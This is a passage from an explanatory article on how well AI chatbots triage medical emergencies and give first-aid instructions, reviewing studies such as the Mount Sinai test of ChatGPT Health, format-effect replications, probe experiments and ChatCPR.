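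People with minor complaints probably cause few of these deaths, because they don't need a bed on a ward. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* cites research that found the main cause of crowding to be admitted patients waiting for beds, rather than the unnecessary visits hospitals had first blamed. *The effect of low complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* found that for every ten extra low-complexity patients who arrived in eight hours, sicker patients stayed 5.4 minutes longer on average and waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a doctor. That study covered 4.2 million visits to 110 departments in Ontario, according to NEJM Clinician.

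Those low-complexity patients walked in, had low triage scores and went home. Someone with chest pain who comes in because of a chatbot's warning may need blood tests and hours of observation, so the effect could be larger. Even so, given the Ontario figures, crowding is a weak reason to stop a system from sending people to hospital when they can get there on their own.

An ambulance crew with one patient cannot go to another. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) quotes an emergency medical technician who describes being tied up with a patient frightened by an AI reply while a critical call came in nearby. The article also notes that an emergency visit in the United States can cost far more than seeing a family doctor. Its evidence is a Reddit discussion among clinicians, so it does not show how often either problem occurs. Still, the risk of keeping a crew from another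 patient suggests setting a higher threshold for "call an ambulance" than for "go to the emergency department" when the patient can travel safely.

Too many warnings could also teach people to ignore the ones that matter. The Copenhagen dispatchers did not consistently act on an AI tool whose alerts were mostly false. But they saw alerts all day, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms twice a year. Many people already disregard urgent advice from human services. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults to England's health line between 2013 and 2017. Only 69% of callers given the most urgent kinds of advice went to an emergency department, though that figure does not show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

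In the same data, about 11% of callers whom the service directed elsewhere or told to look after themselves went to an emergency department anyway. Hospitals admitted 39% of them, about the same proportion as among callers who went after receiving urgent advice. Those who ignored milder advice may have got worse or known something the call handler did not. A system that advises home care should therefore not discourage people from seeking help if they still feel something is wrong.

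### When a question is worth the delay

A question can prevent both errors, but a person with a real emergency loses time while answering it. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes a 1980 model with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor doesn't test below the lower threshold because the disease is too unlikely, and treats without testing above the upper one. A test is useful only between the two, where its result could change what the doctor does.

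Suppose the person who has been taking extra paracetamol for toothache has a 10% chance of a dangerous overdose, and that missing an overdose is 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral (both numbers are invented). If one unnecessary referral counts as 1 unit of harm, referring the person immediately has an expected harm of 0.9, because there is a 90% chance that the trip is unnecessary.

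The system could first ask about the dose. Suppose 90% of people with an overdose and 20% of those without one give a worrying answer, and the system refers only those who do. The expected harm from missed overdoses is 10% × 10% × 10 = 0.1, and from unnecessary referrals it is 90% × 20% × 1 = 0.18. The total is 0.28, which is 0.62 less than if the system referred everyone without asking. The question takes half a minute, a delay that makes almost no difference in paracetamol poisoning.

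For the collapsed father, by contrast, the system should say to call for help before it asks anything. Suppose the chance of cardiac arrest is 60% and the cost ratio is 100. A question that perfectly identified cardiac arrest would at most avoid the 40% chance of an unnecessary ambulance, a gain of 0.4. If the delay destroyed 1% of the benefit of calling, the expected loss would be 60% × 1% × 100 = 0.6. The real loss would probably be much greater, because half a minute is at least a tenth of the three to five minutes that matter most. An unconscious man also needs an ambulance whatever the cause, so the question would prevent even fewer unnecessary calls than this estimate assumes.

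Current models often fail to ask for more information when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patient messages that arrived in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19.0% of cases, or 33.5% when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often they advised a non-urgent medical visit instead. Each reply was given a single label, so a reply that asks a question after a page of advice may not count as asking.

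One of their examples suggests why that strictness is reasonable. When asked what to do about feeling dizzy, ChatGPT advised sitting down, listed more than a dozen warning signs that would justify calling 911, and discussed common causes before asking its questions, which a dizzy person might never reach.

Asking a question also helps only if the model uses the answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that details beyond the main complaint did not improve their triage. In CARE-Bench, by contrast, average accuracy with the short instruction was 58% across all stages and 74% once the patient had disclosed everything. Some of that difference may arise because asking is the right step in fewer of the final-stage cases. Developers should therefore check that answers improve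 the system's decisions before delaying people with questions.

### Adding a warning or replacing the answer

The right threshold also depends on whether the referral replaces the answer or is added to it. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor scald. If the system says only "go to hospital", the person makes a wasted trip and never learns to cool the burn under running water. If it gives the cooling instructions and adds a line about when to call for help, a needless warning does much less harm, because the person still gets the answer and can judge whether the warning applies. If missing an emergency is 10 times as harmful as needlessly replacing the answer, the threshold for replacing it is 9%. If a needless warning does a tenth as much harm as a needless replacement, that ratio becomes 100, and the threshold for adding a warning is 1%.

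Replacing first-aid instructions with a referral also does less good in a real emergency than giving both. A child who reads only "call 999" loses the chance to start compressions before the dispatcher answers. An emergency must therefore be even more likely before the system should replace the instructions.

However, if the extra line tells everyone to call now, many people will, including those who don't need to. Conditional advice, such as "call 999 if the burn is on the face or the skin looks white or charred", reduces unnecessary calls. But each extra warning makes the next step harder to find, as the dizziness example shows.

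### Who should choose the cost ratio?

No single ratio suits everyone, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge with the examples of a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. Clinicians have no agreed way of setting thresholds either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the right threshold depends on the condition, how ill the patient is and how individual doctors and patients weigh the risks.

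The choice can even change which system looks best. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented cases based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. It scored them under three sets of penalties for errors, and each set produced a different winner. When missed emergencies carried the heaviest penalty, a rule that sent every patient to hospital immediately beat all three models. Half the test cases were emergencies, which favours such a rule. When unnecessary referrals were penalised heavily, the winner was a small model that had told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately.

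These disagreements are a reason to choose the ratio openly. A system without a stated ratio still uses one implicitly, and its developer may never have examined it. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system either ask about priorities or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. Asking makes sense for a hospital setting up a triage tool, but someone whose father is lying on the floor should not have to discuss priorities before getting an answer. The developer of a public chatbot therefore has to choose the default, preferably with emergency clinicians and with different ratios for different kinds of harm.

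Many decisions are the same under any reasonable ratio of the harm of a missed emergency to the harm of an unnecessary call. With a 60% chance of cardiac arrest, the system should say to call if a missed arrest is at least two thirds as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, which nobody disputes. Ratios of 5 and 10 lead to different advice only when the probability of an emergency is between 9% and 17%.

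Taken literally, the formula would make a system slower to send an uninsured American to hospital than an insured one with the same symptoms, because an unnecessary visit costs the uninsured person more. Most clinicians would rightly object. It would be better to use the same threshold for both and, when the problem is not immediately dangerous, mention cheaper places that can treat it, such as an urgent care clinic.

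## How well do AI systems recognise an emergency?

In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published the most prominent test of a consumer AI product on emergencies. They tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched less than seven weeks earlier, and found that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure is easy to misread because it comes from only two illnesses, and similar tests give very different figures when researchers ask for the answer in another form.

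### How the ChatGPT Health study worked

The researchers used 60 vignettes, which are short written patient cases. Both vignettes in a pair gave the patient's symptoms and history, but only one included measurements such as vital signs or blood results. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance or transport. There was one reply to each version, for a total of 960.

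A typical vignette was written in a patient's voice but included as much detail as a doctor would give. In one, a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes says he has felt very thirsty and a bit sick today, and he lists a glucose level of 320, a blood pH of 7.31 and several other results. He has early diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill him if it isn't treated. In this condition, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that acids build up in the blood.

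The test of ChatGPT Health used forced choice, which means the model had to answer with one of a few letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to explain the situation in at most 150 words and state its confidence as a percentage. The prompt, reprinted in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), required it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

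The product did worst at the two ends of the scale. Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade news site, reports that it told 64% of patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. It correctly sent the patients with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) to hospital, but the emergencies it handled wrongly were ones where the danger was still building.

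In many of those failures, the product described the danger in its explanation but gave advice that did not account for it. For example, the asthma reply mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but told the patient to wait. At least in these cases, the product apparently had the medical knowledge it needed but failed to turn it into the right recommendation.

The advice was more accurate when the vignette included vital signs or laboratory results, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's comment on the study. People writing from home usually don't have these measurements.

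### When someone plays down the symptoms

People often mention what someone else thinks, as in "my husband says it's just a bug". epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that such comments shifted advice towards less urgent care in the Mount Sinai study, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 10 of 100 patients would get less urgent advice without the comment, that odds ratio means about 57 of 100 would get it with the comment. The 10 is invented for illustration, and the odds ratio alone doesn't show how many patients were affected. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect.

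Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the same comments on two other models, using the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions, whether or not the version included a comment playing down the symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 versions without such a comment and in only 3 of 16 with one. The samples are small, but the drop is large, and the symptoms were the same in both groups. A relative's opinion is some evidence of how ill a person looks, but it should not outweigh the symptoms of ketoacidosis.

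### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

The 52% covers only the four vignettes for which the study's doctors accepted no answer except "emergency department now": an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. For 24 others, the doctors also accepted seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The rate therefore excludes the stroke and anaphylaxis patients whom ChatGPT Health sent to hospital, and it would have been lower if the researchers had included them.

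ChatGPT Health replied to four vignettes, each in 16 versions, and under-triaged 33 of the 64 cases. These were 28 of the 32 asthma cases (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases (16%). It told patients with ketoacidosis to go to hospital in the other 27 cases, although Healthcare Brew reported that it did not.

The product nearly always under-triaged one asthma patient, described in two ways, and usually triaged one patient with ketoacidosis correctly. The 16 versions make the result for each patient more reliable, but they cover only these two illnesses, so neither "half of all emergencies" nor "half of serious illnesses" is a fair summary of the results.

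Doctors may also disagree about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The doctor who audited replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. That is one doctor's opinion against that of the three who set the original standard. But if the standard is open to dispute, most of the 33 errors are too.

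### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Digital Health Insights, a company spokesperson also said that the product is intended for conversations in which users add context over several turns. Gizmodo reports that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk.

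The Mount Sinai researchers replied that their vignettes were clearer and more complete than what most patients would write. They argued that if the product fails on these vignettes, it is unlikely to do better with less clear or complete descriptions.

Both arguments are reasonable, and researchers can test them by changing the form of the question. Models should do better when they can answer freely if OpenAI is right, whereas more natural messages should make the results worse, or at least no better, if the Mount Sinai team is right.

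### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two experiments, which gave different results. The first used their own 17 cases, written by language models under a doctor's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the cases in the exam format and also replied in prose to versions written as patient messages. Their average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient messages.

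In an asthma case, the researchers changed only whether the models answered with a letter or in prose. Each model answered 25 times in each form. With letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care 0 times, GPT-5.2 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. All three recommended it every time in prose, and two Claude models did so in both forms. For three of the five models, a test with letters would therefore have shown a dangerous failure that did not appear when the model wrote a normal reply.

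Their larger experiment used the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes themselves, in one version each. A language model rewrote each as a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked all the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models then answered in four formats. Two AI judges read the prose replies and assigned each a letter from A to D. The last column of the table covers only the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

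| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the model did worse when it answered in prose than when it gave a letter. Across all 60 cases the formats differed by less than six percentage points, but for the four emergencies the under-triage rate was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Asking for prose raised that rate by 19 points with the original wording and by 29 points with patient-style wording. Patient-style wording made little difference when the model had to give a letter, but more when it answered in prose.

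ChatGPT Health performed about as well as the other models when tested on the same single version of each vignette. In Mount Sinai's released data, its answers fell within the accepted range on 80.0% of the 60 cases, compared with 81.8% for the other models. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but this is the result to compare with the 16.7%. The 52% includes versions with relatives' comments and obstacles to care, which the larger experiment left out.

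### When the advice depends on a missing fact

The 50% figure is weaker confirmation of the original finding than it first appears, because every prose reply that the judges marked as under-triage was scored C, meaning advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

For ketoacidosis without measurements, the replies typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The advice was conditional because the right action depends on a fact the system does not have. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored "get seen today" as a C.

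A patient who has ketoacidosis and follows that advice will usually go to the emergency department. If he has a meter and test strips, the readings should be high, and if he has none, the advice is to go in anyway. Someone with the same thirst and nausea but normal readings avoids an emergency visit. Reducing the reply to a single letter loses this difference and counts the reply as a missed emergency, even though its conditions cover the emergency.

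The scale adds to the problem because it has no level for same-day care. A judge has to group "be seen within hours" with either "go now" or an appointment the day after tomorrow. For the asthma patient, prose replies advised going to urgent care or an emergency department that day, so a C understates their urgency.

These models usually give conditional advice when they triage in prose. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 prose replies to patient-style messages made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the patient had not given, as did 34 of the 48 replies about the four emergencies. The replies asked the patient at least one direct question in 37% of cases, and asked for a measurement before deciding in 9%. A one-message test scores a reply that asks a question as final, though in real use the patient might answer it.

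Still, conditional advice is less safe than "go now" because it works only if the patient reads as far as the condition, can carry out the check and interprets the result correctly. A feverish or confused person may do none of these. Conditional advice also gives someone reluctant to go to hospital a reason to delay. It would therefore be as misleading to count every conditional reply as a success as to count them all as failures.

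The doctor who audited the scoring rated 20 of 23 replies as clinically safe, in a sample the researchers had deliberately weighted towards hard cases. The doctor then reviewed the 15 most disputed replies again and, each time, agreed with at least one AI judge about what the reply literally recommended. But the doctor's own view of the right level of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. The judges had mostly interpreted the replies correctly, and the disagreement was about which level of care was medically appropriate.

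### Why the first conclusion changed

An earlier version of the replication covered only the 17 cases, and its title attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability". The revised title says "not only model capability". The researchers say their earlier claim, that natural conversation prevents triage failures, does not hold in general.

Several weaknesses in the 17-case experiment explain the change. It altered more than one thing at a time, since the natural messages came without the background instructions used in the exam format. Some of the shorter messages also left out measurements. The experiment also used different cases from Mount Sinai's. Its ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and had vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath, which is far more obvious than the original patient's thirst and mild nausea, so it is unsurprising that all five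 models caught it every time.

The asthma results also depend on the case. When the models replied in prose to natural messages, they sent the asthma patient from the 17-case set to the emergency department 90% of the time. But for Mount Sinai's asthma case without measurements, no judge found a clear "go now" in any of the 12 patient-style replies. Letting a model write freely can therefore reveal a correct recommendation in one case and make the recommendation less urgent or more conditional in another.

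The larger experiment is also limited because a model writes a new reply for each format. If its prose reply is scored C and its letter answer is D, the advice itself may have changed as well as the scoring. The paper's discussion calls the two "identical advice", which the design cannot establish. The experiment shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but not how much of the original failure came from the format and how much from the model.

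The researchers also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. They tested the other models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and safeguards that a consumer product adds. Each model answered each case only once or twice per format, and a single doctor checked the rewrites and audited the judges.

Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the format. When the researchers told models to reason like a frontline clinician, and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gap may change if the test is repeated, but neither model's result represents AI triage in general.

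### Where inside a model the answer changes

A reply that names respiratory failure but advises waiting suggests that a model can detect danger without advising urgent care. Researchers cannot inspect the internals of ChatGPT Health to check this, but they can inspect those of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the same 60 vignettes. Each model read identical case text, with or without an instruction to answer with a letter. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a case might need the emergency department.

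While the models were processing the case, the probe separated such cases from the rest almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00), and the format made no significant difference. Just before the answer, the AUROC fell to about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model, to 0.80 to 0.84 in the larger one, and to chance in Qwen. With the letter instruction, the strongest activity at that point related mainly to the instruction, and the features that the researchers had identified as medical were inactive.

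This fits the idea that the problem arises when a model turns its assessment of the case into an answer. However, the urgency signal weakened about as much when the models were about to write prose, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the formats gave different results. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. When the researchers altered some of the internal features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 letter answers changed.

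The prose format also had mixed effects on accuracy. With patient-style wording, it raised the smaller Gemma model's score from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. The smaller model often chose "in the next few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". Shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised its score to 69.8%, so much of its apparent failure came from the original order of the letters. A test designer could easily mistake this letter-order effect for poor medical judgement, although these are small models and a frontier system may behave differently.

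### When the facts arrive one at a time

OpenAI's defence relies on later messages being able to supply what the first one leaves out. That helps only if the model changes its assessment when it should, and a September 2026 study, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, suggests that models often do not.

The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, increasingly long portions of conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Language models had generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians had written another 50. Each model rated the patient at five points in the conversation, the first after four turns. The ratings used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale used in American hospitals that runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent).

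Performance was measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises large errors more than small ones. With the complete hospital record, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70. After the first four turns of a generated conversation, they scored 0.32 to 0.47. About fifteen more turns of symptoms, history and vital signs left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.33 to 0.46 by the end. Scores were higher in conversations written by clinicians, but they also showed no clear improvement as the conversation went on.

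The researchers removed parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Deleting the opening turns, where the patient states the main complaint, generally lowered agreement with the correct rating, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. When asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both picked out warning signs in the later turns, and they found more of them in the most urgent cases. The four open models gave the correct rating a lower probability as the conversation went on. Turning on the models' extended reasoning did not generally help.

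Three emergency clinicians rated 50 of the generated conversations and could choose when to commit to an answer. They tended to wait for later turns, and each scored at least 0.887. The models mostly committed earlier, and the best one scored 0.295. Triage nurses in real hospitals make errors fairly often, so the clinicians' high scores suggest that the right answer was unusually clear in these conversations. Ambiguity is therefore a less likely explanation for the models' low scores.

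Every model in the study rated some of the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were, at every point in the conversation. These results do not show how often chatbots miss emergencies, because the patients were already in an emergency department. Rating a level 1 patient as level 2 can be a grave error there, but a chatbot that made the same mistake would still send the person to hospital. The lower levels also depend partly on how many kinds of test or treatment a patient will need, which an answer system has no reason to predict.

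The test also has the model read an interview in which a nurse chose the questions. A model might make better use of answers to its own questions. The evidence on this is mixed, because in CARE-Bench, where patients disclosed information in stages, accuracy was higher once everything was known. OpenAI may be right that real conversations differ from the Mount Sinai test, but that does not mean that models perform better in them.

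### Which emergencies do they catch?

The table shows where the frontier models are dependable on the four emergency vignettes. It gives the number of replies, out of 12, that told the patient to go to the emergency department now. Where the two AI judges disagreed about the prose replies, it gives both judges' counts.

| Emergency | Original format | Patient-style, prose | Patient-style, letter |
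|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with blood results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Models reliably recognise an emergency when the message describes textbook symptoms or includes an alarming measurement. The ketoacidosis case with blood results was handled correctly in every format, and ChatGPT Health recognised the stroke and severe allergic reaction in the Mount Sinai vignettes. Models are less reliable when someone is getting sicker but can still walk, talk and describe the illness calmly, and the message includes no alarming measurement. They usually recommend care soon in those cases, which may be too late.

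Models can refer even the asthma patient to emergency care. When Yamin and colleagues asked models for a plain yes or no, the models caught nearly all of the same emergencies but also made more needless referrals. Part of the apparent failure to recognise emergencies is therefore a high threshold for acting on them.

Decision models, which give a probability for each level of care instead of writing text, can also be used to look for emergencies early. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 of them on 233 synthetic cases, and the best assigned the right level in 72.1%. The best AUROC for spotting emergencies was 0.87, using only basic details, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With a 5% margin of error, that model could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies. The other half would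 need more questions, and they probably include many of the people whose danger is least obvious.

Good results on strokes and allergic reactions are little evidence of how a system would handle the father who has collapsed and is making snoring noises. The Mount Sinai vignettes are messages from the patients themselves, and someone in cardiac arrest cannot write one. To handle the message about the father, a system has to recognise agonal breathing from a bystander's mistaken description, the task experienced dispatchers find hardest. The researchers have not yet extended their work to children, medication safety or languages other than English, so their results are just as little evidence of how a system would handle the person who has been taking extra paracetamol for toothache and feels fine.

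## Are the first-aid instructions they give correct?

A system can recognise an emergency and give advice to call for help, but still give the wrong first aid. Recent tests suggest that general chatbots now give most of the basic steps of CPR correctly but leave out many of the finer ones. The evidence is weaker for choking, severe bleeding and children's emergencies because most of those tests used old or very small models.

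### How researchers check the instructions

Researchers usually give a model a question or scenario and compare its reply with a list of steps from a first-aid guideline. Raters, often doctors, mark each step as present, incomplete or absent. In the better studies, the raters don't know which model wrote the reply.

A simple count gives every step equal weight. The checklist for the father might have eight items: call an ambulance, start compressions, push on the centre of the chest, push fast enough, push deep enough, let the chest rise fully after each push, send someone for a defibrillator, and keep going until help arrives. A reply that omits only the ambulance call scores seven out of eight, the same as one that omits only letting the chest rise, though the first omission is far worse. Some researchers therefore score the basic steps separately, and others cap the score of any reply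 that contains a dangerous instruction.

*HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) tested a small model that runs offline on a phone, using 41 questions with reference answers that followed Australian and New Zealand guidelines. It scored replies from 0 to 5, but capped the score at 1 if a reply contained any of twelve errors, such as advising someone to give water to an unconscious person. A reply that only said to call emergency services could score at most 2, because the researchers had in mind places where no ambulance is within reach.

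Four larger language models scored the replies. To check these judges, the researchers mixed in 45 answers of known quality, and every judge scored all of them in the right range. On the real replies, any two judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, but they were within one point of each other at least 92% of the time.

Other studies ask raters for an overall impression, which tends to produce higher scores. Professionals and laypeople gave ChatGPT-3.5's answers about cardiac arrest and CPR an average of 4.3 out of 5, according to *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review. Yet *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI chatbots* (2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 left out two thirds of the key messages in the European resuscitation guidelines. The two studies used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But omissions are hard to notice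 in a fluent answer, especially without training. In the first study, laypeople rated the answers 4.5 for comprehensiveness, while professionals rated them 3.9.

### Missing, wrong and superfluous steps

First-aid instructions can fail in three ways. A step may be missing. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o did not mention naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. A step may contradict the guideline. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies* (Kular and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o advised a pulse check before CPR on a child, although American guidance tells untrained rescuers to skip the pulse check. Or a step may be unnecessary, such as using an adrenaline injector in a reply about a heart attack.

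Studies of the same model can seem to contradict each other because they count different failures, such as omitted instructions and incorrect ones. The 2024 comparison with the European guidelines also found that 77% of ChatGPT-3.5's statements and 84% of GPT-4's conformed to them. A headline could therefore accurately describe GPT-4 as missing most of the guideline or as mostly right.

Leaving out a step can be as dangerous as getting one wrong. West and colleagues gave GPT-4o's overdose replies the maximum score for safety, presumably because nothing in them would hurt the patient. But someone who has stopped breathing after taking opioids can die if nobody gives them naloxone.

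Labels also differ between studies. When the smaller GPT-4o mini listed teamwork and communication among the components of good CPR, Kular and Kumar counted this as a "hallucination", the usual word for something a model makes up. Hospital teams do need both, so other researchers might have called the advice superfluous. This makes hallucination rates from different studies hard to compare.

### What the systems of 2023 got wrong

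*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (Murk, Goralnick and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test. The researchers asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight spoken questions about CPR and typed the same questions into ChatGPT. Two emergency physicians evaluated all the responses.

Nearly half of the voice assistants' responses were unrelated to CPR, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. One was about a film called *CPR*, and another linked to Colorado Public Radio. Only 28% suggested calling emergency services. About a third gave CPR instructions, and just 12% gave them aloud, the most useful form for someone using both hands for chest compressions.

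ChatGPT gave the most relevant answers, while the voice assistants mostly failed to understand the question. But the answers that contained instructions often left out what a rescuer needs to know. Of these 17 answers, 71% described where to put the hands, 47% how deep to push and 35% how fast, according to Popular Science's *Don't ask Siri and Alexa for CPR instructions*. Chatbots that searched the web did no better that year. When Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Chatbots Fail to Generate Guideline-Consistent Content on Resuscitation*, asked Bing and Bard about someone who isn't breathing, the average checklist item was fully covered in only about a tenth of the replies.

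In *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?*, Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 22 emergencies, 20 of them in children, and ran each case three times per model. The models named the right diagnosis 94% of the time. But they reliably advised an emergency call in only 12 of the 22 cases and gave correct first aid in 9. In three cases they told parents to use advanced techniques meant for professionals.

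The researchers set a strict standard, tolerating no errors across the six replies to a case. Their answer key also has some oddities. In two cases, a bee sting and a fall from a tree, the parent says that an ambulance is coming or that they have called one, yet the key expects advice to call. In another, blood is spurting from a boy's wrist. The researchers write in their description of the case that he needs a tourniquet, but their key lists a tourniquet among the advice a model should not give. The models of 2023 were clearly unreliable in children's emergencies, but "safe in about half of cases" is a rough figure.

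### A review of 19 studies

Birkun (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation*, collected 19 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Seventeen tested written advice, one tested spoken conversation and one tested video that a model had generated from text. In all, 89.5% of the studies found flaws:

- 57.9% found incomplete instructions.
- 57.9% found inaccurate instructions.
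- 36.8% found superfluous guidance, either irrelevant or potentially harmful.
- 15.8% found that a system failed to produce what the researchers had asked for.

These are percentages of studies, not of replies. A study with one bad reply in a hundred counts the same as one in which every reply was bad, and the review includes studies close to both extremes. So the 89.5% (17 of the 19 studies) does not mean that a person asking for first aid has a nine in ten chance of getting bad advice. A careful study of dozens of replies is likely to find at least one flaw, and the same is probably true of a study of human instructors.

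The studies also differed so much in their questions, guidelines and scoring that averaging their results would mean little. Birkun, the review's only author, declares that he led four of the studies, which gives him a stake in the conclusion, although other people led the other 15. He also points out that some researchers played down errors visible in their own data, so it is worth reading the studies' results and not just their conclusions.

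Because the review ends in 2025, much of its evidence concerns models that few people still use. It supports testing a system before trusting its first-aid instructions, but it can't show how good today's systems are.

### ChatCPR against emergency dispatchers

The most favourable results so far come from ChatCPR, a free CPR coach that researchers at the University of California San Diego and several partner institutions described in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2026. They first tested six general models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral. The simulated emergencies included a drowning and a collapse while jogging, and the patients ranged from toddlers to older people. Their checklist separated basic steps, such as where and how fast to push, from advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

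The researchers then built their own agent to fill the gaps they had found. They tested it in the same simulations and on recordings of 12 real emergency calls, in which they compared its instructions with what the dispatchers had said. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* gives these results:

| Who gave the instructions | Test | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
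|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | Simulations | 90% | 70% |
| Lowest general model | Simulations | 79% (Gemini) | 61% (Llama) |
| Highest general model | Simulations | 97% (Grok and Claude) | 75% (ChatGPT) |
| ChatCPR | Simulations | 100% | 100% |
| ChatCPR | 12 real calls | 100% | 99% |
| Dispatchers | 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |

ChatCPR's perfect score in the simulations is unsurprising, because the researchers designed it to correct the errors that general models made in those same scenarios. The real calls are a better test because they were a separate set, and the differences between ChatCPR and the dispatchers on those calls were statistically significant. The dispatchers' omissions were not trivial. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* says they included assessing the patient, how deep and fast to push, and letting the chest rise.

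However, the callers on the recordings were talking to a dispatcher, and nobody performed CPR by following ChatCPR's instructions. The study therefore can't show whether a frightened person would understand those instructions, follow them or start CPR any sooner, and it did not measure survival. The dispatchers were also doing more than reciting steps. A dispatcher whose caller is struggling to drag a heavy man off a sofa may rightly leave out the finer points of technique, but would lose marks for doing so.

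In all 12 calls, the dispatcher had given CPR instructions, so someone had already realised that the patient might be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers typically miss about one arrest in five, and these calls can't show how many ChatCPR would miss. The recordings were also publicly available, and may not be typical of emergency calls. The university says that ChatCPR won every comparison, but with so few calls, even 12 wins out of 12 would be statistically compatible with losing about one call in four.

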